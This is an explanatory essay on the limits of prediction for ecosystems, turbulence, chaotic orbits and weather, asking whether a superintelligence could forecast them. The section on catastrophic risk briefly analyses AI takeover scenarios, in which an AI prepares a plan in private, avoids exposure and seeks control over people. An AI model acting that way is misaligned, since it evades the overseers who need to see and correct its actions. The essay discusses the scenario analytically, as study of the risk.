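# Could a superintelligence predict organisms, ecosystems and the planet?

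## What does it mean to predict a living system or the planet?

Scientists who study predictability ask how accurately, and how far ahead, the best possible method could forecast a system. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines predictability as the upper limit of prediction accuracy. It places complex systems somewhere between a mechanical clock, whose parts interact so simply that its course is easy to forecast, and a rolling die. Cells, animals, ecosystems and the climate all fall in this range. Knowing the limit helps researchers decide whether to look for a better method, because a new method can add much accuracy only if current forecasts are far below the limit.

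The limit on prediction matters to a dispute about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best human experts, even working in large groups, at nearly all cognitive tasks. In arguments about advanced AI, some people assume that such a system could model an organism or the whole Earth well enough to plan with few or no experiments. Others think its predictions would be limited too, by chaos (small differences in the starting state growing exponentially), noise, missing data or the amount of computation required.

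Could an agent work out what a microbe would do in a lake where it has never lived, without releasing it there? Biologists have faced a version of this problem with genetically engineered algae, which companies want to grow for fuel. Open ponds are the cheap way to grow them, but algae escape from open ponds. Two earlier assessments of the danger had reached very different conclusions, and neither rested on field data, so Szyjka, Mandal and colleagues (2017) ran a trial, reported in *Evaluation of phenotype stability and ecological risk of a genetically engineered alga*. With approval from the US Environmental Protection Agency, they grew an alga carrying two added genes outdoors for fifty days, set out tanks up to 50 metres away to catch any that escaped, and also grew the strain in water from five local lakes. The alga reached the tanks, though colonisation fell off quickly with distance.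 In the lake water it did not outcompete the native algae, and its effect on them was indistinguishable from that of its unmodified parent.

The lake-water experiment did not settle what would happen in the long run. Eckerstorfer, Dolezel and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Applications of GM Microorganisms*, point out that it lasted about a month, that a later change in conditions could let a quiet population expand, and that engineered algae may behave differently in open ponds than in the laboratory. An optimist about superintelligence would say that it could have filled these gaps by reasoning much better from the existing evidence, while a sceptic would say that only observing the lake could supply the missing facts.

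### State, model, skill and horizon

The *state* of a system is the full set of values that describes it at one moment. For the lake, these are the number of cells of every species, the nutrient levels, the temperature and the motion of the water, at every point. A *model* is a rule that takes a state and returns a later one. No real model of a lake works with the full state. Modellers use *coarse-graining*, which means describing the system by averages or large-scale variables, such as total algae per litre, and leaving out the fine detail.

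*Skill* measures how much better a forecast is than a simple baseline, such as the historical average. One common form is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the baseline scores 0. The *forecast horizon* is the furthest time ahead at which a forecast still has useful skill, and how much skill is useful depends on the user. Xu and colleagues imagine farmers who need weather forecasts to be right 80% of the time and can get that up to ten days ahead. Someone who needed only 60% would have a longer horizon in the same atmosphere.

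### Three things a forecaster might want to know

*Trajectory prediction* is forecasting the particular course a system will take, such as how many cells of the new alga will float in the north bay on 14 July. *Statistical prediction* is forecasting how often outcomes will occur, such as the number of summers out of a hundred in which the alga will bloom. *Response prediction* is forecasting how the system will change if someone intervenes in it. A regulator deciding about the alga mostly wants response prediction, which is hard to check because it compares a lake with the alga to the same lake without it, and only one of the two will ever exist.

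Success at one kind of prediction does not guarantee success at another. A century of records might give good bloom statistics for the undisturbed lake but be almost useless for predicting what a new species would do there. A forecaster can also sometimes predict a response without being able to follow the trajectory, or even knowing the mechanism. In *Data-driven prediction of colonization outcomes for complex microbial communities*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) added the gut bacterium *Enterococcus faecium* to about 300 microbial communities grown from the stool of 24 donors. It colonized 32% of them. They trained machine-learning models on the communities from 20 donors and tested them on those from the other four, giving the models only the list of species present beforehand. Given one community that the bacterium colonized and one that it did not, the models ranked the pair correctly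 more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those models were built from hundreds of actual introductions, without a theory of the bacteria. The method also assumes that all the communities follow the same rules, which is reasonable for flasks in one laboratory but less so for lakes. Some of the needed knowledge may be less detailed and easier to get. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) found through experiments and theory that communities whose species fluctuate in abundance are easier to invade than stable ones. If that held for lakes, an agent could learn something about the alga's chances by watching whether the resident species' numbers fluctuate.

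### Laplace's intellect

The best-known picture of perfect foresight comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated 1902), he imagined an intellect that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and can analyse all these data. For such an intellect, "nothing would be uncertain". He took his inspiration from astronomy, where Clairaut had calculated the 1759 return of Halley's comet by allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Laplace thought the path of a single molecule of air was just as fixed as a planet's orbit, and seemed less certain only because of human ignorance.

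Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, break the intellect's powers into parts: it can measure the exact starting state, it knows the exact laws, and it can compute any later state arbitrarily fast. They then imagine forecasters with unlimited computing power who lack some of the rest. Their test case is a pond of fast-breeding fish. The state is one number, $r$, the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. One forecaster believes that each week

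$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1 - r_t)$$

The true rule differs slightly, changing the next week's value by at most 0.005. Suppose a second forecaster knows the true rule but has imprecise measurements. This forecaster cannot say what $r$ will be after two months, but can still give sound probabilities by running the rule forward from many possible starting values (Frigg and colleagues used 1,024) and recording the results. The forecaster with the slightly wrong rule does the same from the same starting values. After two and four weeks, the two sets of probabilities agree fairly well. After eight weeks, they barely overlap, and the forecaster with the wrong rule assigns high probabilities to outcomes that do not happen.

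That example uses a single equation chosen to make a point, and other philosophers deny that ordinary weather forecasts face a similar problem. But it does show that inexact data make a forecast less precise, while a wrong law can also make its probabilities misleading.

Laplace's argument also requires the exact state of the world. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the standard reply that, in a chaotic system, approximately correct data do not yield an approximately correct forecast for long. Laplace's intellect also observes the world from outside, whereas an AI would be part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism, on which the present state and the laws fix everything that follows, from predictability. The future could be fixed and still take more computing power to predict than anyone inside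 the world could have. Collecting the data would itself be hopeless. Light from a light-month away can reach Earth within the month, so an exact one-month forecast of everything on Earth requires the state of everything within a light-month.

A forecaster that is part of the world it predicts faces another obstacle, because revealing a prediction can change what happens. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers a device designed to act against any prediction of its behaviour revealed to it. Such a device is physically possible. A similar problem can arise in forecasting a lake, because the people who manage it can read the forecast and respond to it.

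### Three kinds of limit

An agent can fall short of Laplace's intellect for physical, epistemic or computational reasons. A *physical* limit applies when physics rules out getting something the forecast needs. No instrument can measure every molecule in a lake with perfect precision, and on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, some events have no prior cause to find. An *epistemic* limit applies when the agent could learn the facts but has not. For example, nobody may have sampled the lake's viruses or found out which of its grazers will eat the new alga. A *computational* limit applies when the agent has the data and the laws but cannot finish the calculation in time to use the result.

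So an agent may lack the exact state for a physical reason or an epistemic one. The difference matters because physical limits are fixed, though people may still be a long way from reaching them. Better instruments, more experiments and better inference push back epistemic limits, and faster chips and better algorithms push back computational ones.

Statisticians make a related distinction between *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data or better reasoning could remove, and *aleatoric uncertainty*, which remains, for a given observer, however well that observer knows the system's rules. The observer matters because two observers can be uncertain to different degrees about the same system. Laplace illustrated this with three urns, A, B and C, one full of black balls and two full of white. The contents of the urns stay the same, but the probability that a ball from urn C is black is one third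 for someone who knows nothing more, one half for someone who knows that urn A holds white balls, and one for someone who knows that A and B both do.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a die roll is also deterministic given enough microscopic information, and counts as aleatoric only in a model too coarse to track it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the division as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". A ranger who samples the lake once a week has to treat daily swings in the algae as noise, while an agent with a thousand sensors and a good wind model could predict some of them.

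Computing power shifts the line too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this exact by asking for the shortest description of some data that uses a model able to run within a time budget $T$. The description has two parts:

$$\text{MDL}_T(X) = S_T(X) + H_T(X)$$

Here $S_T$ is the length of the model, which captures the structure the observer can find, and $H_T$ is the length of what remains, which looks random to that observer. With more computing time, the observer can find structure in some of that remainder. For example, well-encrypted text looks random to anyone who has neither the key nor enough computing time to break the cipher, but is readable with either one.

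So a biologist calling a process random is not by itself evidence that a superintelligence would find it random. Sensors and processors alone also can't fix what *The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model includes the right variables. If what happens to the alga depends on a virus that no one thought to include, another year of nutrient readings will not help much.

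### How capable an agent, and which limits bind it?

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines artificial superintelligence as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A system that is superhuman in only one domain, like the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, does not count. As a rough yardstick, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in a tenth of the time or less.

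The DeepMind report sets a very high but finite bar for superintelligence, below the theoretical maximum, an idealised agent called AIXI that no computer could run. Heninger and Johnson set a higher bar than the report does. They allow any amount of thought and computation within the laws of physics, so any limit they find also applies to weaker systems.

Genewein and colleagues then list what would still constrain a superintelligence. The right-hand column applies their list to the lake.

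| Limit | What it covers | At the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light; the energy cost of erasing information; maximum computing speed; maximum information in a finite space with finite energy | A computer of a given size and energy supply can track only so much detail |
| Real time | Experiments that no one can simulate precisely enough run at nature's pace; big simulations take time as well | A fifty-day trial takes fifty days |
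| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and making the others costs time and energy | Someone has to build the sensors and dig the test ponds |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge; finite precision of measurement | Unsampled species, coarse readings |
| Complexity theory | Some problems need impractical amounts of computation, at least in the worst case | The exact best plan for managing the lake may be out of reach |
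| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem: some questions have no general method of solution | Probably nothing a lake manager would notice |

The row on ignorance groups together knowledge the agent lacks for now and precision that no instrument could ever reach, though only the limit on precision is permanent.

Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could do something concrete, such as cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. They give the example of chess, where provably perfect play needs an exhaustive search through a game tree too large for any computer, so a superintelligence will never manage it. This hardly matters, because programs that search a tiny part of the tree already play extremely well. To rule out a practical feat, a theorist would have to show both that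 the problem is hard and that it has no good approximate solution, and few such results exist. For many problems, the only way to learn how good the approximations are may be to find them and run them.

The warning applies to quick arguments on both sides. No agent will ever predict the lake cell by cell, but the regulator only wants to know whether the alga will take over, and a coarse model might predict that well or badly. Genewein and colleagues take a position on this in one place, where they write that novel organisms and complex weather systems cannot be simulated with sufficient precision over longer time horizons. They give no figures for "sufficient" or "longer", and whether a prediction is good enough for a particular plan depends on those figures.

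### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

In many accounts of an AI takeover, the AI carries out a complicated plan that works the first time. It could prepare such a plan quickly and in private if it needed no experiments, but testing its ideas on real cells, machines and people would require time and laboratories, and failures might expose it. Heninger and Johnson add that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Limits on prediction can also reduce safety, because the people overseeing a powerful AI would struggle to foresee the effects of its actions, and an intervention in a lake or an atmosphere can end in disaster when whoever ordered it misjudges the response. Some harms, such as poisoning a lake, also need very little foresight.

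## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

For a simple chaotic system, a short calculation gives the forecast horizon. Suppose the forecaster's error about the starting state is $\delta_0$, and that it grows exponentially at a rate $\lambda$, the *Lyapunov exponent*:

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, $\Delta$. Setting $\delta(T) = \Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives

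$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each *Lyapunov time*, $1/\lambda$. Because the starting error appears only inside a logarithm, making it a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, about seven Lyapunov times, however good the measurements already were. In the fish pond that Frigg and colleagues imagined, errors double each week on average, so a thousandfold gain in precision adds about ten weeks. The next thousandfold gain, presumably much harder to get, adds the same amount. Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

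A chaotic system can still have a long prediction horizon. The solar system's Lyapunov time is about five million years, according to *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020). Knowing the planets' positions a thousand times better would therefore add some 35 million years. The rate at which errors grow is also only an average. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the climate physicist Palmer (2024) shows that errors in a simple chaotic model barely grow from some starting states and grow very fast from others. Weather forecasters estimate which case they are in by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and measuring how fast they diverge.

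### Twelve bounces of pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, to find how many bounces ahead anyone could predict a ball's path. Three round disks of radius $R = 2$ cm stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps of at least $L = 5$ cm between them. The ball bounces among them without losing speed.

Imagine two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance $db$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at places where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ measures how far off centre the balls hit. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave the disk on paths that diverge by $2\,d\theta$. By the time they have crossed the gap, the distance between them is at least

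$$2L\,d\theta \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db$$

So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at $10^{-10}$ m, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is at least $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk dead centre while the other missed it. With a launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, we could predict about six bounces, and making it ten thousand times more accurate would add only about six more.

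AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the smallest possible error in the ball's position because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. For a real steel ball, the principle allows a much smaller error. The two uncertainties multiplied together must be at least $\hbar/2m$, where $\hbar$ is a tiny constant of nature and $m$ is the mass, so the limit is very small for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best trade-off between the two leaves an error of less than $10^{-17}$ m over one gap. Reaching that precision would be extraordinarily difficult, since the atoms in the ball and disks are constantly moving. But even that would raise the prediction limit only from 12 bounces to about 22, so the argument doesn't depend much on the exact size of the smallest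 possible error.

Solving the quantum equations for the ball would not help either. The ball's wave function spreads as fast as the ordinary error, and once it covers the board, it gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

### Lorenz's argument about many scales

More accurate measurements always let a forecaster predict a pinball's path further ahead, if only by a bounce or two. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. There may be a fixed limit to how far ahead it can be predicted, however small the starting error, unless that error is zero.

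The argument depends on the atmosphere having motions of many sizes. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres wide contains clouds, and each cloud contains many smaller eddies. As Palmer recounts, Lorenz noted that errors in forecasting the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside them faster still. Once an eddy becomes unpredictable, it starts to spoil the forecast of the larger motions around it. Measuring smaller eddies extends the forecast by the time errors take to grow from those eddies into larger motions, but that time gets shorter as the eddies get smaller.

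Palmer gives a worked example. Suppose a weather model divides the air into boxes 10 km wide and forecasts low-pressure systems well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes brings in smaller motions, in which errors grow (say) twice as fast, so it adds three and a half days. Halving it again adds half as much. An infinitely powerful computer that kept on halving would reach

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) \times 7 \text{ days} = 14 \text{ days}$$

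The ratio of one half is a round number for illustration. In three-dimensional turbulence, the standard theory says that an eddy of size $\ell$ turns over in a time proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, set out a version of the argument due to Lilly, in which an error takes about one turnover time to pass from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies turn over in a time $T_0$, the horizon for an error that starts in infinitely small ones is

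$$T \approx T_0\left(1 + 2^{-2/3} + 2^{-4/3} + \dots\right) \approx 2.7\,T_0$$

A forecaster who can see every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size can already predict turbulence about 99% as far ahead as is possible. All further improvements together would add only about 1%, whereas in ordinary chaos the next thousandfold improvement would add as much time as the last one did.

Valadão and colleagues express the same contrast through the growth rate of errors. In ordinary chaos, $\lambda$ is the same for all small errors. In turbulence, it depends on the error's size $\delta$ (here an error in wind speed) as roughly $\varepsilon/\delta^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which energy passes down from large eddies to small ones, per kilogram of air. An error half as large therefore grows four times as fast. Adding up the time spent at each size gives, apart from a constant factor,

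$$T \sim \frac{\Delta^2 - \delta_0^2}{\varepsilon}$$

As the starting error $\delta_0$ shrinks to nothing, $T$ approaches the fixed value $\Delta^2/\varepsilon$, whereas the logarithmic formula would let it grow forever.

Lorenz estimated how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, using a simplified model. Durran and Weyn (2016) plot a version in which the error starts only in motions 38 metres across and spreads to larger ones over the next three days. Motions of a given size become unpredictable once the error at that size has as much energy as the wind. Lorenz found that motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) reports that his limit for the atmosphere as a whole was slightly over two weeks, and that recent studies with full weather models have reached similar figures.

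In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer, Döring and Seregin proposed that name for the 1969 limit, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. Popular accounts usually trace the butterfly effect to a three-equation model that Lorenz published in 1963. That model is chaotic in the ordinary way, so a forecaster can predict it as far ahead as they like by making the starting error small enough. The model cannot show the real butterfly effect because it does not describe how motions of different sizes interact.

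### Objections to Lorenz

The main complaint about Lorenz's model, as Rotunno and Snyder explain in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy that such flow doesn't normally have. The distribution matters because it determines how quickly small eddies turn over. If the energy in motions with wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves per unit of distance) falls as $k^{-5/3}$, smaller eddies turn over faster and their turnover times add up to a finite total. If it falls as $k^{-3}$, a simple estimate gives eddies of every size the same turnover time, so the total is infinite. Leung and colleagues accept that the equation describes the atmosphere poorly, but cite Rotunno and Snyder's finding that the distribution of energy affects predictability much more than the choice of equation.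 Their own simulations pointed to a finite horizon even in the $k^{-3}$ case.

A more serious difficulty is that mathematicians have proved the opposite of Lorenz's claim for two-dimensional flow with viscosity (internal friction). In such a flow, the error at any given later time is at most a fixed multiple of the starting error, so a precise enough measurement would allow a forecast any distance ahead. Leung and colleagues show how both results can hold. When the energy falls off more slowly than $k^{-3}$, the multiple keeps growing as a model includes finer motions, until the model reaches eddies so small that viscosity smooths them out. No weather model can include eddies that small, so the precision the theorem requires is out of reach.

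Some disagreement remains. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) used two-dimensional equations without viscosity to argue that interactions among many motions can make the large ones more predictable. The real butterfly effect also may not be what limits most forecasts today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were in the largest motions, where better observations can still help.

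### Can heat alone randomise the wind?

Suppose a superintelligence could measure air down to the scale at which viscosity smooths it out, about half a millimetre near the ground. Below that scale, errors again grow as they do in ordinary chaos, so more precise measurements should extend the forecast, but only very slightly. For a 10 m/s wind with eddies a kilometre wide, Valadão and colleagues put the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's momentum with its viscosity, at around a billion. The Lyapunov time is then about three thousandths of a second, and each thousandfold gain in precision adds about a fiftieth of a second.

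Soon even this stops, because air consists of molecules in random thermal motion. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether this motion could make large eddies unpredictable with no other source of error. They began with the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, in a form that includes thermal noise:

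$$\partial_t \mathbf{u} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\nabla p + \frac{1}{Re}\nabla^2\mathbf{u} + \sqrt{\Theta}\,\nabla\cdot\boldsymbol{\xi} + F\mathbf{f}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $Re$ the Reynolds number and $F\mathbf{f}$ the force that stirs the fluid. The remaining term is the noise, where $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is a random stress and $\Theta$ is its strength. For air near the ground, $\Theta$ is about $2.6 \times 10^{-39}$, so engineers normally leave the term out.

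No computer can solve these equations for real wind. The best simulations with thermal noise reach a Reynolds number of about 500, and the wind near the ground has one of about 200 million. Bandak and colleagues therefore used the Sabra *shell model*, which replaces the whole flow with one complex number $u_n$ for each size of eddy, every size being half the one before:

$$\frac{du_n}{dt} = i\left(k_{n+1}u_{n+2}u_{n+1}^* - \tfrac{1}{2}k_n u_{n+1}u_{n-1}^* + \tfrac{1}{2}k_{n-1}u_{n-1}u_{n-2}\right) - \frac{k_n^2 u_n}{Re} + \sqrt{\Theta}\,k_n\xi_n + Ff_n$$

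The bracketed terms pass energy between neighbouring sizes, much as real turbulence does, and the other terms are the viscosity, noise and stirring from the full equations. The model describes only the strength of motion at each size. It has no positions in space, so it contains no whirls of air.

They ran the model many times from the same starting state, changing only the random thermal kicks. This noise made otherwise identical runs spread apart, first at the smallest sizes and then at larger ones. At the size they examined most closely, the spread in speeds was ten thousand to a hundred thousand times larger than thermal noise could cause there directly, because it had grown from differences at smaller sizes. As they raised the Reynolds number, which also made the noise relatively weaker, the spread did not shrink. It settled into a fixed pattern that was the same for two kinds of noise.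 This behaviour, in which outcomes stay random even as the noise that sets them off becomes vanishingly small, is called *spontaneous stochasticity*.

For eddies larger than about 10 cm, the time until an eddy of size $\ell$ became fully random was

$$t = 3.4\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3}$$

Near the ground, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.04 m²/s³, so $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ is about 2.9. For an eddy one kilometre across, $\ell^{2/3}$ is 100, and the time is $3.4 \times 2.9 \times 100$, or roughly 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). For a 100-metre eddy the time is under four minutes, and for a 10-centimetre one it is about two seconds. The formula does not include the temperature or the strength of the noise. It does not apply to a storm a thousand kilometres wide, because air at that scale moves mostly horizontally in a thin layer and the turbulence is of a different kind.

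The pinball calculation suggests that a forecaster could not avoid the problem by tracking the molecules themselves. A molecule of air travels a hundred or more times its own width between collisions, so each collision multiplies an error in its path by a factor in the hundreds. Quantum uncertainty in the molecule's position would grow larger than the molecule within a few collisions, in less than a billionth of a second. Thermal noise is therefore a physical limit for any forecaster, however intelligent.

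*Butterfly effects* (Pielke, Shen and Zeng, 2024), a reply to Palmer, argues that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules wipes out so small a disturbance. Valadão and colleagues tested this idea in the shell model by disturbing the flow only at sizes where viscosity dominates. The disturbance first shrank by several orders of magnitude, then grew exponentially. With thermal noise included, it shrank only until it was as small as the noise, and after that it was indistinguishable from the noise. A particular butterfly may therefore make no identifiable difference, but this doesn't make the weather more predictable, because thermal noise is always present.

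### What remains unproved

Bandak and colleagues say that their result rests on a shell model and may not apply to real fluids. Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one had yet proved the real butterfly effect for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations. The question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, on whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions. Mathematicians have proved, however, that the Euler equations, which describe an ideal fluid with no viscosity, allow infinitely many different futures for many rough starting states. Spontaneous stochasticity would be how this non-uniqueness appears in real fluids, whose viscosity is small but not zero.

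A laboratory test may be possible. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (Tuteri and Freitas, 2026) simulates a chain of pendulums, each with a rod half as long and a weight half as heavy as the one above. The chain's equations follow from Newton's laws, unlike those of a shell model, and someone could build the chain mechanically or as an electrical circuit. So far it has only been simulated. In the simulation, thermal noise at the small end spread to the largest pendulum within a fraction of one of its swings, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on the particular equations of the Sabra model.

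A forecaster may not need the proof, because Palmer and colleagues (2014) found evidence for the effect in weather simulations and operational forecasts. Their evidence covers errors that are small compared with weather systems but still much larger than the scale of viscosity, a range that includes the errors in every achievable forecast. In the tests Palmer describes, AI weather models failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors. The 2014 paper also found that the effect comes and goes in the real atmosphere, so the horizon is longer than average on some days. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guarantees that predictability will eventually run out but does not determine how fast.

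### Three black holes

Even a system without air or many scales can reach a floor on precision. Boekholt and colleagues simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other under gravity. The masses swing around one another chaotically until one is thrown out. Newton's laws also work backwards in time, so the researchers ran each simulation forward to the ejection and then in reverse to check whether it returned to its starting point. If it did not, tiny errors in the calculation had grown large enough to change the masses' paths.

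With about the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic, roughly half of 1,212 starting arrangements failed the test. Each thousandfold improvement in accuracy removed only about a fifth of the remaining failures. The paper then applied these results to three black holes of a million solar masses each, about a parsec (3.3 light-years) apart. A parsec is $10^{51}$ Planck lengths, and below one Planck length known physics no longer gives a reliable account of space. Even with errors as small as one Planck length, up to 5% of the systems would still fail, and in those a displacement of that size at the start could change which black hole escapes.

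That 5% applies to black holes with no overall rotation, which the researchers had expected to be the most chaotic case. A follow-up, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (Boekholt and Portegies Zwart, 2023), found that rotation raises the share, mainly because the three black holes stay together longer. The share was about 30% for black holes with a typical amount of rotation and about 50% for smaller systems. No one knows whether a shift of one Planck length means anything physically, but Boekholt and Portegies Zwart point out that the pull of other bodies in the universe usually disturbs the system more than that.

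This is ordinary chaos, and the logarithmic formula applies. Prediction has a hard limit here because some of these systems last for so many Lyapunov times that no physically meaningful precision is enough to predict them over their whole lifetimes.

### What stays predictable

The statistics of a chaotic system can often be predicted even when its exact path can't. When Boekholt and colleagues compared crude simulations with extremely accurate ones, the same starting point often led to very different lifetimes for the trio, but the distributions of lifetimes were so similar that a statistical test could not distinguish them. In the turbulence simulations, too, the probabilities for an eddy's speed settled into a predictable pattern although the speed itself was random. Those probabilities are mostly what an engineer needs to design an aircraft wing for turbulent air.

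Forecasting a chaotic system's statistics does not always work. Heninger and Johnson warn that the statistics of some chaotic systems drift unpredictably, and that other systems can settle into several quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. A forecaster may then be unable to give even reliable odds. Heninger and Johnson add that a superintelligence might find regularities people have missed, but could not recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

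Variables that change slowly can also be predicted further ahead. Leung and colleagues write that forecast skill beyond two weeks comes mainly from averaging over time and from the parts of the climate system that change slowly. No one can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day three months from now, but a season's average temperature depends partly on the ocean, which changes much more slowly than the air above it.

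A chaotic system can have parts that are not chaotic. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) mapped the outcomes of three-body encounters in finer and finer detail, until neighbouring starting positions differed by less than a hundredth of a Planck length. At every level of detail, some regions were chaotic and others regular. In a regular region, a microscopic disturbance doesn't change the outcome, so a forecaster can predict the outcome of a system that started there without knowing its exact starting position. Skilled pinball players similarly keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its path is chaotic.

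## Has AI broken the two-week limit on weather forecasts?

Weather forecasting is the best-measured test of how far better reasoning can extend prediction. Forecasters publish global predictions every day and can check their accuracy within days. AI models have made the test cleaner because most of them start from the same estimate of today's weather as the physics-based models they compete with. When these AI models do better, the improvement comes from better inference rather than better measurements of that day's weather.

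No one can yet forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead with useful skill. But two meteorologists reported in 2026 that an AI model can follow the real weather for about a month if it starts from exactly the right state, and they think this is evidence against the two-week limit.

### Where the two weeks came from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit to work by Charney and colleagues in 1966, though people often credit it to Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in one of the first computer models of the global atmosphere, and extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks. Newer simulations give a slightly longer limit. Researchers run the same model from almost identical states and measure how long the difference between the runs keeps growing. In models fine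 enough to simulate storm clouds directly, it grows for about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Those figures are for the *intrinsic* limit, which would remain even if the starting errors were almost zero. The *practical* limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict with the measurements and models they have. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten days, and estimated that cutting the starting errors to a tenth would extend it to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. Meteorologists' usual rule of thumb is that the useful range has grown by about a day per decade as satellites, computers and models have improved.

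### How an AI model forecasts the weather

A physics-based model divides the air into boxes and solves the equations of motion for all of them, in steps of seconds or minutes. An AI model learns its rule from records. The usual training data are a *reanalysis* called ERA5, which reconstructs the past weather of the whole globe by combining observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere $\mathbf{x}$ at one time and predicts the state a step $\Delta t$ later:

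$$\mathbf{x}(t+\Delta t) = \mathcal{NN}_\theta(\mathbf{x}(t))$$

Training adjusts $\theta$, the millions of numbers inside the network, until its predictions match about 40 years of records as closely as possible. Each prediction usually covers a step of 6 to 24 hours. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, takes six-hour steps, so a ten-day forecast needs 40.

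AI weather models take far less computing time to run than physics-based ones. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) used 16 hours of processor time to make five three-day forecasts with Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei. A physics-based model of similar resolution took 2,900 hours, and one fine enough to simulate storm clouds took 1.3 million. It is less clear what the networks have learned. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) found that differently built networks represent the atmosphere in similar ways, and suggest that the networks may be solving physical equations, though perhaps not the ones meteorologists use.

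AI weather forecasts are good. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google DeepMind models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It scored each system on how far its probabilities were from the temperatures that occurred over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the error score of the better AI model, WeatherNext 2, was 25% lower than the ensemble's. However, weather services usually correct their raw forecasts statistically before publishing them, and a standard correction cut the ensemble's score by 14%. WeatherNext 2's score was about 13% lower than that corrected score.

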